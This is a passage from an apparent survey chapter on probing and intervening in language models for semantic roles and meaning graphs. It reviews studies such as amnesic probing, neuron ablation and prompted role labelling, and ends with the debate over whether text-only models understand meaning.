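Because a model that generates text cannot parse a sentence before writing it, Huang and colleagues' GiLT builds its graph word by word. After choosing each word, and before computing that word's vectors, GiLT scores the possible links between it and the earlier words. It predicts how many links the word should have and adds that many, starting with the highest-scoring. From the partial graph, it then computes each earlier word's number of links, distance from the current word and depth below the root. GiLT uses these features to adjust its attention to each earlier word.

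Huang and colleagues trained a separate version for each scheme and compared them with a plain transformer of 252 million parameters. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better. The BLiMP score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence than to the ungrammatical one. The last column is the average score on six sets of more detailed grammatical tests.

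| Structure added | Perplexity | BLiMP | Detailed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 75.1 | 72.1 |
| Syntax trees | 15.5 | 76.1 | 72.3 |
| PAS graphs | 15.0 | 73.0 | 75.7 |
| DM graphs | 14.9 | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| PSD graphs | 14.9 | 75.7 | 79.7 |

All three semantic schemes improved scores on the detailed tests more than syntax trees did, even though these tests measure grammar. Enlarging the plain transformer to 334 million parameters, slightly more than GiLT has, did not help, so the gains do not come from size alone. The graphs have no labels, so they connect "plays" to both "Haag" and "Elianti" without recording who plays whom.

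The answer depends on the scheme. Using PSD improved scores on both grammatical tests, while using PAS raised one by 3.6 points and lowered the other by 2.1. PAS parsers also benefit most from correct syntax trees, which may be why PAS adds less here. But the ranking of the schemes is uncertain. When Huang and colleagues removed the depth feature from the PSD version, its score on the detailed tests fell from 79.7 to 73.8, a larger change than switching from PSD to PAS.

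The graphs mattered less for a model already trained on a lot of text. On the detailed tests, GPT-2's score rose from 79.4 to 84.6 after further training on newspaper sentences alone, and to 85.5 when that training also included graphs. On four GLUE tasks, the version with graphs scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher.

### Abstract Meaning Representation

DM is close to the surface of a sentence because its nodes are words. Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) is further from the surface because its nodes are concepts and it drops articles, tense and plurals. Software therefore has to match AMR's nodes with words before anyone can probe a model for them.

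Hou and Sachan compared AMR graphs with syntax trees without asking a classifier to predict the links. They turned the nodes of each graph into vectors $Z$, so that neighbouring nodes had similar vectors, and trained a small network to estimate the mutual information between $Z$ and BERT's word vectors $X$. To make the two kinds of graph comparable, they put the estimate $\hat I$ on a scale from 0 to 1:

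$$\text{score} = \frac{\hat I(X;Z)-\hat I(R;Z)}{\hat I(Z;Z)-\hat I(R;Z)}$$

Here $R$ is random noise, which gives the bottom of the scale. The graph vectors paired with a slightly noisy copy of themselves give the top.

BERT scored high on syntax trees and lower on AMR. The syntax score declined in the upper layers, especially in BERT-large, while the AMR score was steady across layers. Context-free word vectors scored well below BERT on syntax but only a little below it on AMR, so context seems to have added little information about AMR.

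This result differs from that of Liu and colleagues, who found that context helped with DM about as much as with syntax. However, besides the difference in schemes, the sentences came from separate collections, and the software that matches AMR nodes with words makes mistakes. Turning the graphs into vectors also lost more of AMR than of syntax. The best classifier recovered syntax trees from their own vectors with an AUC of 0.98, but AMR graphs with only 0.93.

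Hou and Sachan ignored the labels and directions of the links between concepts, so "Obama receives Netanyahu" and "Netanyahu receives Obama" have the same graph. Their score measures whether BERT's vectors reflect which concepts are linked, and a model could do well without distinguishing the host from the guest.

Wu and colleagues report that preliminary experiments with PSD and two other graph schemes gave findings similar to those with DM, but they publish no scores. It is therefore unclear how much their results would change if only the scheme changed and the sentences, layer and probe stayed the same.

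### Who punched whom?

Ordinary text makes roles easy to guess. In "The ball was kicked by the boy", only the boy could have kicked. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* by using sentences in which either participant could plausibly have acted, such as "The tiger punched the panther". They tested BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters. All four were trained mainly to predict words and were not fine-tuned for other purposes.

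The first experiment started from 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and compared each with several variants. Two matter most:

- "The author was saved by the lawyer" has the same roles but different syntax.
- "The author saved the lawyer" has the same syntax but reversed roles.

Denning and colleagues took a single vector for each sentence, from the final full stop or, in BERT, from a special marker that stands for the whole sentence, and measured how similar the vectors were. In all four models, the original was closer to the sentence with reversed roles than to the passive with the same meaning. When 117 people rated the similarity of such pairs, they rated the passive as more similar to the original than the sentence with reversed roles. They also rated the passive as no less similar to the original than a version with synonyms in the same order.

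The experiment measures how prominent the roles are in the whole vector, which is a stricter test than whether a probe can read them. A few hundred of the vector's 4,096 numbers could encode the roles perfectly and still have little influence on a similarity computed over all of them. The passive also adds "was" and "by", so some of the difference may come from those words.

The second experiment tested whether any part of the vector encodes roles. Its 1,200 sentences describe people giving things, in 12 constructions ranging from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". A linear classifier predicted from the difference between two sentences' vectors whether their roles matched or were reversed. It was trained on ten constructions and tested on the other two, with every possible pair held out in turn.

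Most accuracies were below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged about 63%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions were held out. For comparison, about 70% of human participants rated pairs with matching roles as more similar than pairs with reversed roles. That figure reflects similarity ratings, not how accurately people would answer if asked directly who gave the milk.

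The low scores may partly reflect the design of the classifier. Suppose one direction in the vectors encodes the roles perfectly, with +1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman does. Subtraction then gives 0 for a matching pair and either +2 or −2 for a reversed pair, depending on which sentence comes first. A linear classifier has a single threshold, so it cannot separate 0 from both +2 and −2. It can succeed only if the reversed pairs always have the same giver first, and the method description does not specify the order. The near-perfect score on one split suggests that the order was not random. Even so, a probe that identifies the giver in a single sentence would have been a more direct test.

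The position of the vector also matters. DM probes use the vectors of the verb and its participants, whereas this classifier used one vector for the sentence. Diego-Simón and colleagues, who probed the vectors of the participants' names, recovered who follows whom well above chance, even for new names. Roles may be easier to decode from the words involved than from the full stop. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that the information might be encoded at other positions or in a nonlinear form.

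They found much clearer evidence in BERT's attention heads. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes weights for how much every word draws on every other word. For each of BERT's 144 heads, they gave a classifier ten of these weights, between the verb and the nouns, for both sentences. The classifier did best with a head in layer 11, reaching 79% accuracy, and its accuracy with that head was almost the same however much the two constructions differed. In most constructions, the verb drew more on the giver than on the receiver, whichever was the grammatical subject.

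This was an easier test than the one on hidden units because the experimenters had already picked out the verb and the nouns for the classifier. The 79% is also the highest of 144 results. But several other heads did well too, and word order does not easily explain a weight that follows the giver from one construction to another. Attention weights determine what a layer adds to each word's vector, so information about roles could reach the verb through these heads. Denning and colleagues leave open whether BERT relies on them when it predicts words.

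## Testing whether a model uses the structure

A probe can show that semantic tags or roles can be predicted from a model's vectors, but not that the model uses them. Belinkov and colleagues called the evidence from their own translation experiments correlational and wrote that it was unclear whether the system relied on these properties when translating. They suggested changing part of the representation and checking whether the translation changes too. In one experiment they cited, researchers found neurons for tense, number and gender in a translation system and altered their values. This changed the tense of the translations fairly reliably, but number and gender were harder to change.

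### Encoding a property that cannot help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties they don't need for their task. The task was natural language inference, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another. From a training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because the tense of the main verb never varies in this subset, it can't help with the task. They trained several networks on the subset, and the same networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. Then they froze the networks and probed their sentence vectors for the tense of the main verb, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

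| Network | Trained on mixed tenses | Trained on past tense only |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the word vectors | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Recurrent, average over all words | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Recurrent, last state | 80.4% | 78.4% |

The probe did almost equally well in both cases. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the averaging network started from random word vectors instead, its score fell to 63.8% with mixed tenses and 63.1% with past tense only. Both scores are still above chance, and the difference between them is negligible.

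Subordinate verbs still varied in tense, so distinguishing verb forms may have been of some use. The software that selected the past-tense pairs also agreed with the standard tense labels only 89% of the time. A second experiment avoids both problems. Its "sentences" were strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and one string followed from another if both began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c* at a random position in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it from the network's vectors with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors encoded it less well, perhaps because they had less room for irrelevant information.

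These were small networks of an older kind, but the argument does not depend on their design. A translation system's representations can score 88% on semantic tags even if the system never uses the tags. Ravichander and colleagues considered a negative result more informative, because a model that performs just as well after someone suppresses a property did not need that property.

### Removing what the probe found

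Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier, with weight matrix $W$, to predict the property from the model's vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the part that the classifier responds to.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier beats always guessing the commonest label by more than a point.
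4. Pass the cleaned vectors to the rest of the model and measure how much its output changes.

The second step is a projection. With $W^{+}$ as the pseudoinverse of $W$, the cleaned vector is

$$h' = (I - W^{+}W)\,h$$

Since $WW^{+}W = W$, we have $Wh' = 0$, so the classifier now computes the same scores for every word. If $W$ is a single unit-length row $w$, the formula reduces to $h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$, which removes each vector's component along $w$ and leaves the rest unchanged.

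Deleting any part of a vector may hurt performance, whatever that part encoded. Elazar's group therefore ran a control that removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. Only damage beyond what this control causes counts as evidence that the model uses the property. In a second control, they attached the correct label to each cleaned vector and retrained the output layer. If performance recovers, the loss of the label is enough to explain the damage.

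They applied the method to BERT-base, whose vectors have 768 numbers, and measured how often it predicted the right word. In the version shown here, BERT can see the word it has to predict, so its accuracy starts at 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic link labels | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
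| Fine parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named-entity types | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The result for coarse parts of speech is the clearest. Removing 264 random directions lowers BERT's score by about 4 points, while removing the directions for parts of speech lowers it by 32. We can conclude little from the result for syntactic links, because the procedure removed nearly the whole vector and the random control did almost as much harm. A probe reads phrase boundaries easily, but removing them does no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers and no longer need it at the top. They also found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal, but six properties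 are too few to establish that none exists.

When Elazar's group hid a word and had BERT predict it from context, the effect of removing coarse part-of-speech information depended heavily on the kind of word. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In sentences the group inspected, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and" and "final" instead of "a".

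None of the six properties is a semantic tag or a role, but the results suggest how to test those. Semantic tags add most to parts of speech for small words such as "every", "no" and "and", and removal also has its largest effects on these words. The number of labels is an obstacle because each round removes as many directions as there are labels. Fine parts of speech have 45 labels and took 13 rounds. Thirteen rounds with 66 semantic tags would remove 858 directions, more than BERT has. Removing the 13 coarse classes, or a single distinction such as AND against DIS, would be safer. A study should report the semantic result alongside both the random control and the part-of-speech result, since removing semantic tags will also remove much of the grammar they correlate with.

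Newer methods remove less from the vectors. Mean projection deletes only the directions that separate the average vectors of the classes, which for 66 tags means at most 65 directions. LEACE makes the smallest change to the vectors that prevents any linear classifier from recovering the labels. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeats the BERT experiments with both. All three methods reduce probes to roughly the accuracy of guessing the most common label, but the original method has a much larger impact on the model. Some of the damage in the table therefore probably comes from removing information other than the labels. The random control could not have revealed this, because it corrects for the number of directions removed but not for what else they encoded.

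*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) offers a way to check for both kinds of failure. Its measure of completeness runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when a separately trained probe cannot detect the removed property. Probes for other properties should make the same predictions as before the removal. A study of semantic tags could report completeness for the tags and stability for parts of speech, but both are unlikely to be high because semantic tags and parts of speech overlap.

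A model's later layers may also restore information that the experimenter removes from an earlier one. When Elazar's group erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers and let the remaining layers run, probes on those later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers could presumably rebuild the information from other words, or from traces that a linear classifier can't detect. If erasing a semantic tag from a low layer has little effect on the output, the experimenter should first probe the higher layers to check whether they have recovered the tag.

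### Switching off neurons for roles

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) used both probing and intervention to study semantic roles, or who did what to whom. They trained four small language models from scratch on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. They tested for roles with questions instead of labels. For "The dog took a long walk in the park", the question "Who took a walk?" has the answer "the dog". The model reads the question and the sentence, and a linear probe marks where the answer starts and ends. The F1 score measures the overlap between the predicted and correct words.

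| Parameters, without word vectors | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, with probe | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Pretrained and frozen, with probe | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Pretrained and fully fine-tuned | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |

Pretraining adds 12 to 19 points, about half of what full fine-tuning adds to a random model. But Griffiths and Musolesi kept training the word vectors at layer 0 of the "frozen" models, because the marker that separates the question from the sentence was new to the models. When they trained only that marker's vector and the probe, the advantage of pretraining shrank to 2.7 and 3.6 points in the two larger models and vanished in the two smaller ones. Most of the original advantage therefore depends on adapting the input to the task, which an ordinary probe cannot do. The stricter test may underestimate what the models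 encode, since a single vector has to hold everything they need to learn about the format.

Griffiths and Musolesi searched each layer for neurons whose activity differed between roles and selected up to 20 per layer. They set the weights of the neurons for one role to zero, fine-tuned the model on the questions, and measured its score on that role. Without its agent neurons, the smallest model lost 2.9 points on agents and the next lost 1.9, but the third gained 1.9 and the largest gained 14.4. Removing the time neurons lowered every model's score on time by between 2.4 and 4.9 points. They concluded that time neurons matter at every size, while agent neurons help small models but hinder larger ones.

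The evidence for this is weak. Each figure comes from a single training run. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers if the test set has 500 questions, 41 of them about time. In that case, the losses on time questions amount to one or two answers. The gain of 14.4 points starts from a score of only 9.6%, which is hard to reconcile with the 65.8% the same model scored on the full set of questions.

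Their repetition of the experiment on GPT-2 and Pythia, two existing model families, is more convincing. It used five runs per model and a control with random neurons. They trained a probe on the frozen model before switching off the neurons, which tests whether the model and probe use those neurons. The first experiment tested whether a model could learn the task without them.

| Model | Change on agents | Change with random neurons removed |
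|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M | −8.3 ± 1.3 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| GPT-2, 124M | −9.4 ± 2.1 | +0.1 ± 0.8 |
| Pythia, 160M | −1.5 ± 1.1 | +0.2 ± 0.5 |
| GPT-2, 355M | −0.8 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.5 |
| Pythia, 410M | +0.5 ± 1.5 | +0.1 ± 0.6 |

In the smallest model of each family, a few neurons clearly matter for finding the agent, while random neurons don't. In larger models the effect disappears. The +0.5 is well within the margin of error, so it does not indicate a reversal. The claim about time neurons is also poorly supported here: removing them lowered the smaller GPT-2 model's score by 0.5 ± 0.7 points and the larger one's by 3.9 ± 1.6.

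Griffiths and Musolesi attribute the fading to larger models spreading roles over more of the network. A simpler explanation is that 20 neurons per layer are a smaller share of the relevant neurons in a larger model, about 4% in their smallest and under 1% in their largest. Removing a fixed percentage of neurons at every size would be a fairer comparison. Griffiths and Musolesi also switched off whole components, meaning the attention part or the feed-forward part of one layer, and counted how many accounted for 80% of the total effect on agents. The count rose from 2.3 of 4 components in the smallest model to 21.3 of 48 in the larger GPT-2. But as a share of the network it fell from 58% to 44%, so the effect is slightly more concentrated in the larger model relative to its size.

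### Pushing a word along a relation

Instead of deleting information, one can add it and see whether the model's answers move in the expected direction. The polar probe of Diego-Simón and colleagues suits this approach because it assigns each relation its own direction. Like the distance probe for syntax trees, it multiplies the difference between two words' vectors by a matrix $B$ and takes the length of the result, $\delta_{ij} = B(h_i - h_j)$, as their distance. For each type of relation $r$, the probe learns a typical direction $p_r$ and scores the match by

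$$\cos(\delta_{ij}, p_r) = \frac{\delta_{ij} \cdot p_r}{\lVert \delta_{ij} \rVert\,\lVert p_r \rVert}$$

They trained the probe on short artificial texts of five kinds: who follows or helps whom, the order of variables, the layout of objects, family trees and metro maps. In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the probe worked best around layers 12 to 15. The rank correlation with the true structure was about 0.8 for distances and between 0.5 and 0.7 for types of relation. Both correlations were close to zero when the model had random weights. The encoding of the structure is fragile, at least as measured with this probe. Adding two people to the texts about following and helping more than halved the score for types of relation.

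Diego-Simón's group first asked Llama questions such as "Which variable is immediately greater than y?" and compared its confidence in the right answer with the probe's errors on the same text. Llama was less confident where the probe made larger errors about types of relation, but its confidence did not correlate with the probe's errors about distance.

They then intervened on the vector $h$ of the word that was the right answer:

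$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha s\,B^{+}p_r$$

The pseudoinverse $B^{+}$ maps the relation's direction back into the model's own space, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and $s$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. In the middle layers, pushing the word's vector forwards along the relation made the right answer more likely, and pushing it backwards had the opposite effect. Llama's answers therefore depend on something in this part of the vector.

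This goes further than a probe score, but Diego-Simón's group reported no control with random directions, and Elazar's results show that such a control is essential. Adding and subtracting the direction had opposite effects, which is some reassurance, though any direction that makes a word more prominent would also produce opposite effects. Adding $p_r$ to one word also shifts its relation to every other word in the text. A more demanding test would move the wrong person's representation along the direction for "follows" and check whether the model then names that person without changing its answers about everyone else.

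### Asking for the analysis

All these interventions require access to a model's vectors, which the developers of many of the strongest models do not provide. For those models, experimenters can test only what the model writes, for example by asking it to list the roles in a sentence. *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling* (Youm, Jones and Dorr, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in this way and compared it with networks trained for the task. The model received definitions of the roles and rules for the output, but no worked examples. A role counts as correct only if the model marks exactly the right phrase.

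| System | F1 on semantic roles |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, instructions only | 42.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, with a syntactic analysis of the sentence | 44.3 |
| BERT-base, trained on the task | 86.2 |
| DeBERTa, trained on the task | 87.5 |

The published precision and recall for the first row, 46.58 and 35.58, give an F1 of 40.3, not the 42.2 listed, so the syntactic analysis may have added four points instead of two. Either way, the prompted model scores about half as high as far smaller trained models. Stronger models now exist, so this result doesn't set a limit on what prompting can achieve. Prompted results also vary widely. Youm and colleagues list an earlier system that used a frozen Llama model with 8 billion parameters and scored only 6.9, even with retrieved examples and rounds of self-correction.

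gpt-oss-120b may correctly identify more than half of who did what to whom, because exact matching also penalises boundary errors. In one sentence about the price of fruit, the subject of "fetches" is "Fruit" plus a long clause describing its colour. Asked for the first argument of "fetches", the model marked only "Fruit", while the reference includes the whole clause. The model found the right participant but drew the wrong boundary, which exact matching counts as both a missing role and a false one. The same answer would be correct in a semantic dependency graph, which links single words. Youm and colleagues found that the syntactic analysis helped mainly with such boundaries, and hardly at all with choosing the role.

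To write an analysis, a model must also follow the annotation scheme's conventions. The numbered role ARG2, for example, can mark a recipient, an instrument or another participant, depending on the verb. A model could correctly identify who received the ball and still assign that person a different number than the annotators did.

Researchers have tested the same models on syntactic parsing with several kinds of prompt, which shows how much such knowledge helps. In *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing*, Afridi, Ali and Passarotti (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b and Qwen2.5-72B for the syntax trees of 2,077 English sentences. The table gives the percentage of words attached and labelled correctly.

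| Prompt | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| Same three worked examples for every sentence | 67.3 | 65.3 |
| Three examples on similar topics | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Three examples with similar grammar | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| One example, with written reasoning | 70.0 | 61.7 |

A conventional trained parser scored 88.0 on the same sentences. Three well-chosen examples raised the two models' scores by 8 and 10 points without changing the models, so missing structure cannot explain all the points lost in the first row. Choosing examples by grammar rather than topic helped particularly with possessives and forms of "to be", whose labels are largely conventional. Written reasoning helped one model and slightly hurt the other, so any single prompt is a poor basis for comparing models.

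On these figures, gpt-oss-120b, given only instructions, is 23 points behind a trained system on syntax and 44 points behind on semantic roles. The two gaps are not on the same scale, because the syntactic score compares single words and the role score requires whole phrases to match. The larger gap on roles is therefore not clear evidence of the gap between grammar and meaning that some probes have found.

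Fine-tuning on thousands of examples removes most of the uncertainty about conventions. Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025), in *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing*, fine-tuned several language models to write syntax trees as tables. The best, with 9 billion parameters, scored 94.1 on English, against 91.5 for an established parser. Format also affected scores here. GPT-4o mini scored 91.4 when it wrote everything in one table, and 93.5 when it wrote the parts of speech first, then the governors, then the labels. Fine-tuned models can also write semantic graphs, as the 2022 sequence-generation parser did. But a fine-tuned model's score gives only an upper limit on what the model encoded before fine-tuning.

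A model can fail in more ways when it has to produce a richer representation. For DM, PAS or PSD, it has to connect words already in the sentence. For Abstract Meaning Representation, it also has to choose the concepts that serve as nodes. Discourse representation structures, the logical formulas in the Parallel Meaning Bank, also require it to mark the scope of each negation and quantifier. With either of the last two, a model that understood "No guest slept" could score lower for choosing the wrong sense of "guest". Scores on such tasks are informative only if the experimenter reports errors in nodes, links and labels separately.

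With an open model, an experimenter can check directly whether an error arises when the model writes its answer. If gpt-oss-120b labels a role wrongly but a probe on its vectors labels the same role correctly, the vectors contained the information and the model failed to report it in the required form.

### When the model has seen the answers

Language models train on vast collections of internet text, which may include the annotated test sentences. A model could then score highly on a written analysis by reproducing one it has read, even if it could not analyze a new sentence.

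Matsuda and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they tracked accuracy during fine-tuning, reasoning that a model that had memorised the answers would do well almost from the start. Part-of-speech tags were accurate very early, so they suspect that the models had encountered the tagging task before. Accuracy on governors and labels improved only gradually. Second, they added the test sentences and their answers to the fine-tuning data. Scores for governors and labels rose by 2.3 to 5.2 points, so they found no sign that the models had already memorised those answers.

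The second check can miss earlier exposure to the test set. Even after training on the test sentences themselves, GPT-4o mini reached only 97.1 and the 9-billion-parameter model only 94.0. Exposure evidently doesn't lead to perfect recall, so room for improvement does not rule out some earlier exposure. The first check can wrongly suggest exposure, because a model that has never seen the test set may still tag words correctly from the start if it has learned enough about parts of speech in general.

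The risk of memorisation differs between semantic datasets. Anyone can download the Parallel Meaning Bank, so its semantic tags may well be in recent models' training data. The Linguistic Data Consortium distributes the DM, PAS and PSD graphs under licence, which makes copies rarer, though the *Wall Street Journal* articles behind them have circulated for decades. Memorisation is unlikely to explain a score as low as 42 on semantic roles, but a prompted model that came close to a trained parser would need closer examination.

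The surest way to guard against memorisation is to annotate new sentences written after the model's training ended. Altering old sentences so that the correct answer changes takes less work. A model that has memorised the graph of "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA" may still give each man his original role after the experimenter swaps the two names. The experimenter can also rename the labels, for instance by defining "K7" in the prompt as the role of the one who acts. A model that can analyse the sentence can apply the new label from its definition, while one that has memorised the graph will tend to output ARG0 or ACT-arg instead.

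## What success on these tasks says about understanding

A high probe score supports only the claim that a classifier can read the labels from the model's vectors. This is easily confused with the claims that the model uses what the classifier found and that the model understands the sentence. Interventions can support the claim about use, but even that would not establish understanding, partly because the labels cover only a small part of what a sentence means.

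Researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on sequences of moves from the board game Othello and found that its vectors encode the state of the board. The network clearly uses this information. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, when the researchers changed the vectors so that a black disc became white, the network proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board. Othello has 64 squares with three possible states each, so the researchers could list everything there was to represent, but nobody has such a list for the meaning of a sentence.

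### Buying and selling

"She bought a car" and "She sold a car" describe opposite transactions. These are their labels, using the tags of Abzianidze and Bos:

| | She | bought / sold | a | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic tag | PRO | EPS | DIS | CON |
| DM | ARG1 of the verb | top node | edge to "car" | ARG2 of the verb |
| PSD | ACT-arg of the verb | top node | unattached | PAT-arg of the verb |

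The two sentences have the same labels. Their graphs differ at one node, which is "bought" in one and "sold" in the other, but a parser copies the words from its input and predicts only the links and labels. A model that treated the two verbs as synonyms could therefore score perfectly on tagging, labelling and parsing. A model trained on text might confuse them because they occur in similar contexts.

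Discourse representation structures, the logical formulas in the Parallel Meaning Bank, do record the difference. Leaving out tense, the formula for the purchase is roughly

$$\exists e\,\exists x\,\exists y\,[\text{female}(x) \wedge \text{buy}(e) \wedge \text{Agent}(e,x) \wedge \text{Theme}(e,y) \wedge \text{car}(y)]$$

and the formula for the sale has "sell" in place of "buy". With three more conditions for the past tense, each has eight, of which seven match. A parser that mistook buying for selling would thus still get an F1 of 0.88. The measure can also be generous to unrelated sentences. In an example from van Noord and colleagues, the structures for "He smiled" and "She fled Australia" match with an F1 of 40%, and all the matching conditions concern the past tense.

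Even a perfect formula does not specify who has the car after the sale. "Buy" and "sell" are just two different symbols until someone adds a rule that buyers get the goods and sellers give them up. A person who understands the sentences knows this rule.

### What else the labels leave undecided

| | Example | Left open by tags and graphs | In a discourse representation structure |
|---|---|---|---|
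| Quantifier scope | Every student read a book | Whether they all read the same book | One reading recorded |
| Word sense | A bat is stuck in the window | Animal or sports equipment | Sense recorded |
| Reference | Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses. | Who wore the glasses, and whose they were | Pronoun and name can share a variable |
| Entailment | She remembered to lock the door / She forgot to lock the door | Whether she locked it | Different verbs recorded, but the inference needs a further rule |

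The fuller format captures most of what is missing, but the annotators record only the most probable reading, so the data cannot show whether a model represents both readings of "Every student read a book". The first release has 2,057 English sentences in 2,049 documents. Nearly every document is therefore a single sentence, and almost no pronouns have an antecedent in an earlier sentence. The release also has few examples of scope, with 204 negations and 104 implications. A model could get many of these wrong and still score well overall.

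Logical formulas have an advantage for entailment because software can reason with them. Van Noord's group point out that a theorem prover can check whether two formulas are equivalent, although the answer is only yes or no. A semantic tag such as the one for "former" can contribute to such reasoning, but a probe that predicts the tag correctly does not test whether the model would draw inferences from it.

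### Why neither success nor failure settles it

Success on these tasks does not by itself show that a representation encodes even the aspects of meaning that the labels cover. Abzianidze and Bos designed semantic tagging to include the useful distinctions of part-of-speech tagging and the classification of names. Much of a tagging score can therefore come from abilities that earlier probes had already found, especially when a program made the labels from part-of-speech and name categories. Core semantic roles overlap with syntax in a similar way.

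Failure is also inconclusive, because a model may keep the information somewhere the experimenter doesn't look. Denning and colleagues found little trace of who did what to whom in the vectors they tested, but clear evidence of it in BERT's attention. The vectors may also encode roles in a form that a linear classifier can't detect. But Denning's group point out that linear classifiers have recovered many other concepts, including truthfulness, sentiment and plausibility, so a model would have to store roles in an unusual way. This makes it less likely, but still possible, that the classifier missed them.

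The model may also organise meaning differently from the annotation scheme, just as the schemes differ from one another. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports such a mismatch. It tests a theory that, because writers avoid redundancy, entailment between two sentences should affect the probability a language model assigns to them together. The researchers could decode entailment well above chance across many models and datasets, but in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicted. They concluded that real writers are more redundant than the theory assumes. An experimenter who accepted only the predicted direction would have reported that the models had learned nothing about entailment.

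### The octopus argument

A more basic objection is that no result of this kind could demonstrate understanding in a system that has learned only from text. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

between expressions $E$ and the communicative intents $I$ that people use them to evoke. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that someone wants opened. A system trained only on form, meaning the words themselves, sees $E$ but never $I$. Bender and Koller conclude that it has no way to learn the relation, however much text it reads.

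Bender and Koller's best-known illustration has two English speakers stranded on separate islands, exchanging messages by undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and then impersonates one of the speakers. It can manage small talk, and when the other speaker describes a coconut catapult, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when she is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it cannot help, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!", but one failure by a 2019 model proves little about what is impossible in principle.

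The argument applies to fewer systems than its reputation suggests. It doesn't cover those that also learn from images, interaction, or data in which people have marked semantic relations. Many current models have had further training of this sort. Denning's group, for instance, counts human feedback on a model's answers as non-linguistic information.

Bender and Koller's argument also applies to translation, the task used to train the first networks probed for semantic tags. They accept that if systems learned to translate accurately from text alone, accurate translation would not require understanding.

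### Meaning as a network of relations

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls the proof convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not all, and warns against reading it as a finding about how well particular models perform. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related distinction, between sense and reference, from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus but differ in sense, which is roughly the way each phrase presents the planet. A model without access to Venus might still represent the difference in sense.

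Piantadosi and Hill (2022) give the most developed reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They argue that reference cannot be what determines meaning in general, because "justice" refers to no object and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists. A postage stamp could be made of glass, or be a barcode, or be a scent that ants leave on their letters. It is a stamp because of its role, which is that someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this account, called conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and reference is an optional part of its role. The octopus need not know what coconuts look like to use the word meaningfully, just as people used "water" meaningfully for centuries without knowing its chemical composition.

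Text could reveal such roles because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite a model trained on text that recovered the main geometry of colour space, and models that needed only a few grounded examples to align their concepts with the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that simple linear maps can align vectors learned from text with vectors learned from images.

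Alignment suggests, but doesn't show, that the text model represents what the image model does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that two models can have similar geometries without being sensitive to the same property. Fitting a map also normally requires some matched words and images, which the experimenter supplies. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) adds that even theories that base meaning on inference need some contact with the world, to connect seeing a cat with the sentence "this is a cat", and that sentence with what people then do.

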